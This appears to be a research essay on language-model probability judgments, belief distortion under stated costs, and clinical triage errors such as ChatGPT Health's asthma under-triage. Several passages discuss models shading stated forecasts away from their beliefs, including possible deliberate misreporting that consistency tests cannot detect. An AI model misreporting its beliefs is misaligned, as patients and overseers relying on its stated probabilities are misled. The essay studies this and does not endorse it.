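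The formula supports neither conclusion. Llama 3.3-70B scored −69.6 on recommendations, so its two ratings added up to about 30, an average of 15 on a scale where 0 means strongly recommending against. It advised against both acting and not acting. A cautious adviser who rated the action 20 and the alternative 80 would score zero, because those ratings add up to 100.

The two ratings also don't have to add up to 100. In one scenario, a council can either approve a bike-lane proposal as it stands or shelve it for further study, and someone who wants a few amendments could reasonably reject both. Similarly, opportunities and risks can both be important. Rating each at 70 gives +40, as does rating the risks at 90 and the opportunities at 50. The salience result is also hard to interpret because the prompt printed in the appendix calls for a list of three factors and whether each is positive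 or negative, with no rating from 0 to 100.

The paper's practical recommendation to test a model separately for each kind of task doesn't depend on the formula. But detecting skewed advice requires a standard such as the action threshold, and the sum of two ratings doesn't provide one.

### Why complementary answers may not add up

Psychologists studied sums of this kind long before language models existed. Tversky and Koehler's account, set out in *Support Theory* (1994), holds that people judge descriptions of events by the evidence that comes to mind for them. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

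s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The judged probabilities of two alternatives always add up to 1, however biased the evidence. If support for recovery is three times as strong as support for death, the judged probabilities are 75% and 25%, even if the person has thought only of reasons for hope. The paired-sum score would not detect this bias. With more than two alternatives, judging each on its own tends to give a total above 1.

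People mostly keep to this rule when they give numbers. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, gave 440 students short scenarios, two of which had exactly two possible outcomes. For those two, the students' average totals were between 99% and 105%, or −1 to +5 on the *OptimismBench* scale. This is only a rough comparison with people, because the scenarios were different and the students saw both questions together.

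The higher totals came from versions of the scenarios with strong evidence on both sides. In one, two impressive candidates competed for a political award. Neither candidate's win was the good outcome, so optimism can't explain the total of 105%. Windschitl suggests that people thinking about one possibility give too little weight to evidence for the other. In the formula above, if two outcomes have equal support but the alternative gets a fifth less weight than it should, each outcome gets a probability of 1/1.8, or about 56%. That is close to the 54% and 56% that GPT-5.4 gave to success and failure. Many of the *OptimismBench* scenarios offer reasons on both sides, so this underweighting is a plausible cause of the positive scores, though nobody has tested it.

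Totals can also fall below 100%. Windschitl describes an experiment by McKenzie in which people learned the symptoms of two fictitious diseases and then judged patients who had exactly one of them. Among people who had learned about each disease separately, the two probabilities tended to add up to more than 100% when the symptoms fitted both diseases and less than 100% when they fitted neither. *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, also reports conditions that produce totals below 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below 100% and extends support theory to allow for them. Sonnet's negative score could similarly reflect weak evidence for either outcome.

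The gap may be wider when people answer in words than when they answer in numbers. Other students in Windschitl's experiment chose from eleven phrases between "impossible" and "certain", scored from 0 to 10. For the political award, their total rose from 10.3 when both candidates looked weak to 12.4 when both looked strong. The total for students who gave numbers rose only from 9.9 to 10.5. Phrases don't convert neatly into percentages, so only the size of the rise is informative. A chatbot that answers in words could tell one patient that recovery is "fairly likely" and another with the same illness that relapse is "fairly likely", and neither patient would notice a contradiction.

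Acquiescence, a general tendency to agree, would be a simpler explanation of the positive scores, but the evidence for it in language models is poor. Braun, in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, turned two-label questions about legal texts into yes-or-no questions. In English, answers equivalent to "no" became 31% to 203% more common across five models. Braun reads this as a preference for the word "no", whatever it means. But when the question was "Do you disagree?", so that "no" meant the first label, all five models said "no" less often than they had chosen that label under the neutral wording. A bias towards "yes" or "no" alone would not explain why both versions moved the models towards the second label.

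*OptimismBench* cites Braun's study as a test of "yes-bias" in four models, but this gets both the study's size and its result wrong. A model's one-word answers about contracts may also reveal little about the probabilities it would give. For example, GPT-4o moved towards "no" when Braun's English questions were phrased as plain yes-or-no questions, but it gave "yes" too high a probability on Metaculus questions.

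A pull towards the middle of the scale can't explain the scores either. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four older models about single events and combinations of them. The chance of A, plus the chance of B without A, minus the chance of A or B, should be zero. The models deviated from rules like this one in the same pattern as people do. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models, like people, combine what they know with a prior expectation centred on 50%:

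average judgment = (N × true belief + β) / (N + 2β)

Here N is the amount of evidence and β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, a belief of 10% becomes 18% and a belief of 90% becomes 82%, which still add up to 100%. A model could therefore greatly overstate a rare danger and still have a paired-sum score of zero. This would happen if it gave hospital patients a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving when only 2.6% of them died.

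An average score can also hide large errors on individual questions. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked seven models for the probability of uncertain claims and of their negations. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. On average across the models, the total was off by more than 5 points for 86% of the pairs and by more than 15 points for 64%. For GPT-4o, one of the best models, it was off by more than 15 points for 46%. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference. Freedman and Toni didn't report whether the totals were too high or too low.

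Other kinds of incoherence are common too. In another *OptimismBench* test, evidence built up step by step in one direction, and five models moved their estimates the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases in English. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the rule that an overall probability must equal the weighted average of its parts. For example, a patient's chance of survival must lie between the chance with an infection and the chance without one, at a point that depends on how likely the infection is. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times worse than the most coherent. Persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the answer was wrong.

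Asking both questions can at least remove part of the error. If a model gives success a 50% chance and failure a 70% chance, subtracting half of the 20-point surplus from each answer makes them 40% and 60%. The Brier penalties for the two answers then add up to 0.72 instead of 0.74 if the venture succeeds, and 0.32 instead of 0.34 if it fails. The correction helps whatever the outcome because it removes the lean towards the named event, but it doesn't change any optimism or pessimism in the forecast.

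## Whether the stakes change the stated probability

An experiment can help researchers tell a poor estimate from one shifted to avoid the more serious mistake, which they can't do from forecast errors alone. The experimenter asks for a probability based only on the evidence, then opens a new conversation, presents the same evidence along with how serious each mistake would be, and asks again. Because the evidence is the same, a change in the probability is belief distortion.

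Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, ran this experiment on six small models and found that the stated probability changed by around 20 percentage points. They measured only the size of each change, so the result doesn't show whether high stakes make forecasts more alarming.

### One student, with and without costs

One case is a 27-year-old university student with an entry rank of 120 out of 200 and no scholarship, who passed none of four courses in the first semester and none of five in the second. The model plays an academic adviser and gives the probability that the student will drop out. It answers five times in separate conversations, and the average of those answers is its reference belief. The paper doesn't print any model's answer for this student, so suppose the average is 85%.

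The second prompt repeats the record and adds a choice between offering academic support and withholding it. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then drops out. The threshold for offering support is therefore a dropout probability of 100/1,100, or 9.1%, which is not given in the prompt. The model now gives both a probability and a decision.

If the system repeats its 85% estimate but withholds support, it has kept the same probability but weighed the consequences incorrectly. If it says 60% and offers support, the decision fits the stated probability, but that probability has dropped by 25 points. The drop is harmless here because both figures are far above the 9.1% threshold.

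With the costs reversed, the threshold is 90.9%, and a much smaller change, from 85% to 92%, would turn "hold back" into "offer support". Yamin and colleagues check each decision against the probability stated in the same answer, so their decision measure would count this one as correct, and the problem would show up only in a comparison with the reference belief.

### Separating distortion from noise

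The full experiment uses 200 cases, ten from each of 20 public datasets. Most of the datasets cover subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures and spam. Three are medical and cover hospital readmission, breast tumours and heart disease.

Each case appears with five pairs of costs, from a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss to the reverse, so the thresholds run from 90.9% down to 9.1%. Each pair of costs appears in eight framings, including an intervention, an insurance policy, a bet and a choice between a flat fee and payment by results. Two framings state only how the costs or rewards compare, without giving amounts. With two repetitions, this makes 16,000 decision prompts for each model and style of prompting. The models are three versions of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

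Belief distortion error is the average absolute difference between the reference belief and the probability stated with the decision. Even a model that ignored the costs would score above zero, because its answers vary from one conversation to the next. Yamin and colleagues therefore estimate how large the error would be from this variation alone:

noise floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same decision prompt, and σ_A is the standard deviation of repeated answers to the evidence-only prompt. The division by 5 reflects the averaging of five answers, and √(2/π), about 0.80, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute difference if the noise follows a bell curve. They then remove the floor by subtracting squares:

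excess distortion = √(error² − floor²)

The excess is zero whenever the error is below the floor. For example, if both standard deviations are 10 points, the floor is 8.7 points, and an error of 20 points leaves an excess of 18 points.

The subtraction is approximate. It would be exact if the real changes also followed a bell curve centred on zero. If every belief instead rose by exactly 20 points, the same noise would make the excess about 18 points. Yamin and colleagues call the floor a reference rather than a correction.

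The models' excess distortion was between 16 and 24 points when they had to answer without showing any reasoning, and between 10 and 27 points when they were asked to reason step by step, with or without worked examples. These changes are far too large to be noise. Some are as large as the overstatements of risk in the hospital studies, although those studies involved different models.

The models also made decisions that contradicted the probability in the same answer. Without written reasoning, each model did this in between a quarter and a half of its decisions, compared with half for a coin flip, and larger models did hardly better. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate to between 5% and 8% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwen models, but the other three still contradicted their stated probabilities in 15% to 50% of decisions.

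A model can have a high distortion score without responding to the stakes. Besides stating the stakes, the second prompt introduces two possible actions and asks for a decision, and either could change the answer. A model that raised every probability by 20 points whenever it had to make a decision would show large distortion even if it ignored the stakes. The relevant comparison is between answers under different stakes.

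### A test for direction

If a model shades its forecasts to avoid the costlier mistake, it should state a higher probability of danger as a miss becomes more costly. A regression can test this using the logarithm of the cost ratio:

change in log-odds = α + λ × ln(cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm)

The change is measured from the reference belief to the probability stated with the decision. The intercept α is the part of the change that doesn't depend on the costs, such as the effect of being asked to decide. The slope λ is 0 if the costs make no difference and 1 if the model multiplies the odds by the full cost ratio, as the system in an earlier example did when it turned a 5% risk into 34%.

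The table shows three invented models that all start from an internal estimate of 30%. The middle columns show each model's stated probability as a miss becomes more harmful relative to a false alarm.

| Model's behaviour | Miss 1/10 as bad | 1/5 as bad | Equally bad | 5 times as bad | 10 times as bad | Average absolute change | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades to avoid the costlier mistake | 12% | 16% | 30% | 49% | 58% | 16 points | +0.5 |
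| Moves the opposite way | 58% | 49% | 30% | 16% | 12% | 16 points | −0.5 |
| Goes up whenever it must decide | 46% | 46% | 46% | 46% | 46% | 16 points | 0 |

All three would get about the same distortion score, near the bottom of the range for answers without reasoning, but only the first shifts its forecast in the way that asymmetric loss predicts. Averaging the signed changes wouldn't distinguish the first model from the second, because increases under some costs largely offset decreases under others, and both models would average +3 points.

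Some of the framings give a good reason for the second model's behaviour. Suppose a bookmaker offers to pay 1,000 on a stake of 100 if a machine fails. Those odds are fair if the chance of failure is 1 in 11, so a sensible reader might conclude that the bookmaker considers failure unlikely. An insurance premium carries similar information. In these framings the payoffs are both stakes and evidence about the event, and the probability they suggest is the same as the action threshold. That probability is therefore lowest when a miss is most costly, so a model that followed it would have a negative slope.

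Pooling all eight framings could therefore make it hard to tell real shading from sensible use of the odds. The intervention framing and the two that give only ratios test for shading more cleanly, because nobody in them offers a price.

Sampling noise is less of a problem for this regression than for the absolute measure, because random increases and decreases tend to cancel. Errors in the reference belief don't affect the slope if every case appears equally often with each pair of costs. Stated probabilities of 0% and 100% need adjusting because their log-odds are infinite.

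A positive slope would mean pessimistic forecasts for bad events such as dropouts and tumours, but optimistic forecasts for good events such as customer purchases, which are also in the datasets. Bad and good events therefore need separate analyses.

The paper and its appendix report no signed changes or slopes. Yamin and colleagues promise raw values in supplementary files, but for the same absolute measure. They also plan to release the models' individual answers, which would be enough to run the regression without a new experiment.

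### What further training repaired

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on example answers. Each answer gave the model's own reference belief as the probability, and the best decision for that belief and the stated stakes. The researchers left five of the datasets and some of the framings out of training to test whether the models had learned a general method.

Models trained to answer without reasoning had an excess distortion of only 2 to 12 points. Unfamiliar framings added at most 2 points, but unfamiliar subjects doubled or tripled the distortion. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on one specialty would therefore need to recheck the model's probabilities in another.

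The decisions, by contrast, were weaker on unfamiliar framings than on unfamiliar subjects. For five of the six models, the error rate on unfamiliar subjects was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. But when training had left out a whole class of framing, such as the one containing the bet and the trading contract, 16% to 43% of decisions in that class still contradicted the stated probability.

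Training on step-by-step answers produced the most consistent decisions. In familiar framings, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwen models got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong. In unfamiliar classes, however, three of the six models did worse after this training than they had before it when prompted to reason step by step.

None of this makes the forecasts more accurate, because the training targets came from each model's own beliefs, not from what happened. A model that started 20 points too pessimistic would learn to stay that pessimistic. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of language models playing a chess variant with hidden information, draws the same distinction, since a model's actions can match its stated beliefs even when those beliefs are badly calibrated.

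People who ask for medical advice seldom say how bad each mistake would be, and a second experiment comes closer to their situation. In half the prompts, it replaced the statement of how bad one or both mistakes would be with an irrelevant fact. In the student's case, the prompt said that the intervention takes about 45 minutes instead of saying how bad unnecessary support would be. The right response is to give a probability, say which information is missing and make no decision.

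Before fine-tuning, the models answering without reasoning correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of prompts. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%, so the models must have reported that costs were missing from some complete prompts, as well as overlooking real gaps. Fine-tuning raised the scores to 85% for the smallest Gemma and at least 93% for the others.

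### Larger models

It is unclear whether frontier models change their stated probabilities in response to the stakes. Yamin and colleagues leave larger and closed models to future work, and say earlier studies found frontier models imperfect but "fairly coherent". Those studies tested whether models' decisions match their stated probabilities, not whether the stakes change those probabilities.

One of them, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is by some of the same researchers. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and colic in children. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another, where the model could also decline to decide. They never stated or varied the consequences of a mistake.

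The paper's main test was whether the stated probability contained all the information the model used to make its decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 30 of those 50 have the disease but only 10 of the other 50 do, the diagnoses contain information that the probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove the problem.

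Another test, which requires no assumptions about the costs, is whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six results were compatible with a consistent direction but didn't establish one, and Llama's decisions about fever did not move in a consistent direction.

A model could pass both tests and still skew every forecast. If it always doubled the odds of disease before reporting them, each reported probability would still correspond to exactly one belief, so no information would be lost. Decisions would also still move in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting.

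They ran one check that resembles a change in stakes. They told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a proper scoring rule, which gives no incentive to shift a stated probability up or down. The table compares how much the answers typically changed with how much they normally vary under the standard prompt.

| Model | Change after announcing the score | Normal variation | Change expected from chance |
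|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 7.0 points | 8.9 points | 12.6 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 10.8 points | 11.0 points | 15.6 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.5 points | 9.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.8 points | 9.7 points | 13.6 points |

The last column is the standard deviation multiplied by √2, which is how much two independent answers with that standard deviation should typically differ. Only Llama's answers changed by more than this, and because the changes are unsigned, we can't tell whether they rose or fell. The other models' answers changed by less, so the repeated answers may not have been fully independent, but there is no sign that the announcement affected GPT-5 or DeepSeek R1.

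The appendix also includes a prompt announcing an absolute-error penalty, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Comparing a model's answers under the two announced scoring rules would show whether it adjusts its forecasts to suit the score, but the paper gives no results for this prompt.

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) added stakes by asking seven models to bet. The models first gave their confidence on Metaculus questions that had opened after their training data ended. They then saw a market price for each question, had up to $100 to bet, and were told to follow their beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases. GPT-4o and the two Gemini 2.5 models made perfect bets on a coin toss with unfair odds, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle for them.

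Seeing the market price can't easily explain this either. A model that estimates 70% and sees a price of 40% might sensibly lower its estimate to 55%, but it should still bet on "yes", though less heavily if it is avoiding risk. To justify switching sides, its estimate would have to fall below 40%. Pal and colleagues didn't ask for the probability again when the models bet, so nobody can tell whether the models had changed their estimates or bet against them.

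The same study gave models a search tool to use when they were unsure of the answer to a trivia question. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but for some, search use was almost unrelated to confidence. The average rank correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency across the experiments was only 0.17. Each correlation is based on seven models and has a standard error of about 0.4, so the true link could well be stronger.

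*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that even severe penalties often had too little effect on what models did. The models could often describe their uncertainty accurately but acted as if errors carried almost no penalty. If that also happened in medicine, a model could report a patient's risk correctly and still give advice without accounting for how bad a missed emergency would be.

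There is also weak evidence that stakes affect the confidence a model reports in public. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models reasoned privately and then stated how confident they were of winning. The private reasoning included a number in only 40% to 50% of the 480 assessments. In those assessments, the number differed from the stated confidence 20.4% of the time when the statement was a public bet and 17.6% of the time in ordinary debates. If the four experiments contributed equally, each percentage rests on about 50 or 60 cases, so the 3-point difference could easily be chance.

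## The costs implied by triage and risk labels

A chatbot that tells some users to go to hospital and others to wait is applying a threshold for how much risk justifies the trip. That threshold implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, even if no developer chose one. A system's default operating point is the threshold it uses when nobody has told it those costs.

### Working backwards from choices

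The formula for the action threshold p* also works in reverse:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − p*) / p*

A system that recommends hospital when the risk is 20% or higher treats a miss as 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad, and a threshold of 80% implies that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

To find the threshold, researchers need the system's probabilities as well as its advice. For example, they can describe a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once this morning, without pain, and now feels fine. In one conversation they ask for the probability that he needs emergency care now, and in another they ask whether he should go, yes or no. They repeat this for many patients and look for the probability at which the advice changes from "no" to "yes".

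The change is seldom clean, so they fit a curve that allows for some erratic choices:

log-odds of "yes" = −c_FP/β + p × (c_FP + c_FN)/β

Here p is the stated probability and β measures how erratic the choices are. If the fitted curve is −2 + 10p, the system is equally likely to say yes or no at p = 20%, and the cost ratio is (10 − 2)/2 = 4. Because β cancels out, the method gives the ratio of the costs but not their size.

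The ratio relates the advice to the system's stated probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose only 5% of the patients given a 20% risk need emergency care. The advice they get implies that a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm if judged by the stated risk, but 19 times as bad if judged by the actual risk.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method in which each model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They reused the models and diagnostic tasks from their earlier work on stated probabilities. Deferring has its own cost. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss 4 and a deferral 0.3, the best choice is to rule the illness out when its probability is below 7.5%, diagnose it above 70% and defer in between.

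A developer can't reliably find out how cautious a model is by asking it. When asked directly, all the models tended to overstate how much worse they treated a miss than a false alarm. The costs they stated reproduced between 24% and 60% of their decisions, while the costs inferred from their choices reproduced between 61% and 82%. Some of that gap is built in, because the inferred costs were fitted to those same decisions. For Llama, the gap was negligible when it described its costs for a specific case.

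In some settings the models deferred almost every time. Deferring can be sensible, but because the models rarely risked a miss or a false alarm, their choices give little evidence of how they weigh the two. Adding a probability to the prompt made them more decisive and changed the recovered costs substantially, even when the number was the model's own estimate from another conversation. Recovered costs therefore apply to a model under a particular prompt and may differ under another.

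Yamin and colleagues also checked whether errors in the stated probabilities could change the results. Random noise of about 10% changed the typical recovered ratios by at most 2.5%. This suggests that scattered errors have little effect, but it doesn't rule out an effect from skew, since a model that overstated every risk would shift the apparent threshold for all patients in the same direction.

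### "High" or "low" risk of diabetes

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested how four models assign risk labels with and without stated costs. The models labelled 768 records from a public dataset of adult women. Each record listed eight facts, such as age, glucose level and body mass index, and the models rated the woman's risk of developing diabetes within five years as "high" or "low".

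When the prompt gave no costs, all four models leaned towards the label "high". In the dataset, which is a standard one, 268 of the 768 women (35%) had diabetes, so we can calculate from the published rates how many women each model flagged and which cost ratios could justify its labels.

| Model | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share of all women labelled "high" | Cost ratios that could justify the labels |
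|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% | 81% | 1.4 to 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% | 64% | 1.1 to 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% | 74% | 1.2 to 14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% | 67% | 1.1 to 13 |

The last column compares each model's labels with two crude alternatives. Llama-3.1-8B correctly labelled about 236 women "high" and wrongly labelled 255 "high". Labelling nobody "high" would have avoided the 255 false alarms but missed the 236 women, so the model's labels are better only if a miss is at least about 1.1 times (255/236) as bad as a false alarm. Labelling everybody "high" would have caught the 32 women the model missed but added 245 false alarms, so the model's labels are better only if a miss is less than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm.

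These ranges are wide, but none includes a ratio of 1. Each model behaved as if a miss were worse than a false alarm, or it overestimated the women's risk. The labels can't show which, because Liu and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities.

They then told the models how bad a false alarm was relative to a miss, using eleven ratios from 20 times as bad to the reverse. When the prompt said that the two mistakes were equally bad, every model moved towards "low". The median fall in the odds of "high" was between 22% and 68%. This shift is consistent with the models treating misses as worse by default, but adding any sentence to the prompt might have had the same effect.

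Two further tests checked whether the models used the costs correctly. The mirror test compared answers at small and large cost ratios on each side. Raising the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should push the answer towards "high", and raising the cost of a false alarm from 2 to 20 times that of a miss should push it towards "low". The coherence test checked whether the answers for each woman moved in the right order across all five ratios on each side.

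Liu and colleagues ran both tests with three phrasings of the cost sentence, for 12 combinations of model and phrasing. Only the two larger models with the original phrasing passed both tests. With that phrasing, raising the cost of a miss tenfold roughly doubled the odds that Llama-3.1-70B answered "high" and moved its answers in the right direction for 99.9% of the women. Raising the cost of a false alarm tenfold cut those odds by about a fifth and moved its answers in the right direction for 79% of the women.

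Both larger models failed when the sentence was reworded without changing its meaning, and the smaller models failed with every wording. In most of the failures, a larger number moved the answer in the same direction whichever mistake the number described. These results depend somewhat on the ratios compared. When the contrast was 10 against 2 instead of 20 against 2, Llama-3.1-70B's answers moved in opposite directions under the other wordings too.

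The models failed even though they had the information they needed. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers (probes) on the models' internal activity. A probe for diabetes ranked the women about as well as conventional statistical models do, with an AUC of up to 0.83. Another probe identified with perfect accuracy, in the early stages of processing, whether the prompt had made misses or false alarms more costly. This distinction was easy to detect because the two kinds of prompt contain different words. Both kinds of information were still readable when the models were forming their answers, but most of the answers didn't combine them correctly.

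The probes show what information is present in the models but don't identify what produces their answers. The models are from 2024 and had to answer in a single word, without written reasoning. Newer models that reason before answering have done better in tests of emergency advice.

### ChatGPT Health and two kinds of emergency

The best-known failure of AI triage is in the opposite direction from that of the diabetes labels. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it with 960 prompts, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, and varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and remarks by friends or relatives. The system had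 to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had set the correct level of urgency, or two adjacent levels where both were reasonable.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency cases (52%), recommending less urgent care than the doctors did. In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 83 of 128 cases that needed only monitoring at home (65%), mostly by advising an appointment within weeks, and did not recommend the emergency department for any of them.

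The 52% comes from only two illnesses, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the system under-triaged none of 128 cases. The figure therefore shows that ChatGPT Health could fail badly on emergencies that depend on how an illness is developing, but not how often it misses emergencies in general.

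The model's explanations suggest that it had noticed the danger signs. In one asthma case, it described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of inadequate breathing, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A doctor who recognised the same signs would have sent the patient to hospital. But a model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its answer, so we can't tell from these explanations whether the model underestimated the risk or set its threshold for sending patients to hospital too high.

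Findings such as laboratory results made the system less cautious. It over-triaged 95% of the home-care cases without them and 34% with them. It under-triaged 47% of emergencies without findings and 56% with them, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If normal results lowered the system's risk estimate, that would explain the drop in over-triage without any change in the implied costs.

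The effect of friends' and relatives' remarks is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. In cases where two levels of care were reasonable, remarks raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) from a model that allows for differences between cases, but the odds ratio from the raw counts is 4.5. According to the abstract, the shifts happened because people minimised symptoms, and most were towards less urgent care.

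However, "most" means 21 of 40 shifts, and the 40 include 8 that occurred without any remark. According to the methods section, some of the remarks were false alarms rather than false reassurance, and one would expect a nearly even split if the system followed both kinds. The experiment shows that remarks can sway borderline advice, but these totals don't show how far a relative's reassurance lowers the advised level. Of the 32 answers that shifted with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable, and the remarks had no significant effect in cases with a single correct level.

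### Newer models and other answer formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) criticized the strict answer format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They argued that patients don't forbid follow-up questions, demand a confidence score or ask chatbots to choose a letter. In a first study, using their own scenarios, they gave five newer models the same asthma case in two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

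A second study used the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex, obstacles and remarks, and the result reversed. Six newer models under-triaged 17% of the emergency cases with the original prompt, 21% when a patient-style message ended by asking them to answer with a letter, and 50% when they answered freely. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. The scale has no same-day level, so the judges scored these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". The 50% therefore overstates the danger, though same-day care may still be too slow for someone struggling to breathe.

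The newer models seem to have done much better than ChatGPT Health on the original prompt, with an error rate of 17% against 52%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested only the basic version of each vignette, so they consider it fairer to compare their results with ChatGPT Health's on the same four versions, where it made one mistake, or 25%. That figure understates ChatGPT Health's error rate, because one of its three correct answers was for the asthma case without findings, which it got wrong in the other 15 of 16 variants. Four answers are also too few to measure an error rate.

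*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on small open models, reported a result similar to the diabetes study's. Probes of the models' internal activity identified emergencies with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 in both the multiple-choice and free-text formats, but the information was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter. Free text improved accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model and lowered it by 7 to 10 points in the other two. Changing the format can therefore move a model's measured operating point in either direction.

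### Estimate or threshold

Fewer missed emergencies could come from better medical judgement or from a lower threshold. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking newer models about the ChatGPT Health cases. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a yes-or-no decision. Their main analysis excluded cases in which the doctors had accepted either urgent or emergency care, which left 64 emergencies and 512 other cases.

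GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught between 94% and 100% of the emergencies and sent between 12% and 28% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with an unnecessary referral rate of about 10%. All the models the researchers tested ranked the cases well, with AUCs of at least 0.95. They included GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on. Yamin and colleagues concluded that much of the under-triage came from an implicit preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals.

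The counts give only partial support to this conclusion. ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and made about 51 unnecessary referrals, or 84 mistakes. If the two kinds of mistake were equally bad, it would have done better to refer nobody and miss all 64. By the same calculation as for the diabetes labels, its choices make sense only if a miss is between about 1.7 and 14 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio near the bottom of that range would be too low for most emergency services, but it still puts safety ahead of saving resources. (The range depends on the share of emergencies, which was 11% here. It would be lower in a test with more of them.)

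Poor sorting of patients is the other part of the explanation. When the prompt said that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, GPT-5-mini caught about 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral normally increases false alarms too, so this result suggests that the earlier decisions had made poor use of the information the model had. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. They suggest that it may not have weighed misses against false alarms at a consistent ratio.

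The comparison has other weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't published the instructions it gave ChatGPT Health, and the version from January is no longer available. ChatGPT Health also chose between four levels of care, whereas the later models answered yes or no. A change of format alone can alter triage results.

The study is more convincing about the models it tested directly. Across 18 combinations of model and reasoning level, the default cost ratios moderately to strongly favoured avoiding misses. They varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model, so a hospital that switched on longer reasoning could unintentionally change how many patients its system sends to the emergency department.

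Many of these models also adjusted when told how bad a false alarm was relative to a miss, unlike most of the combinations in the diabetes study. Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios, from a false alarm being 100 times as bad as a miss to the reverse. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering came close to the requested ratio over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted when reasoning was off. Claude models always adjusted in the right direction but not by enough, especially at the extreme ratios.

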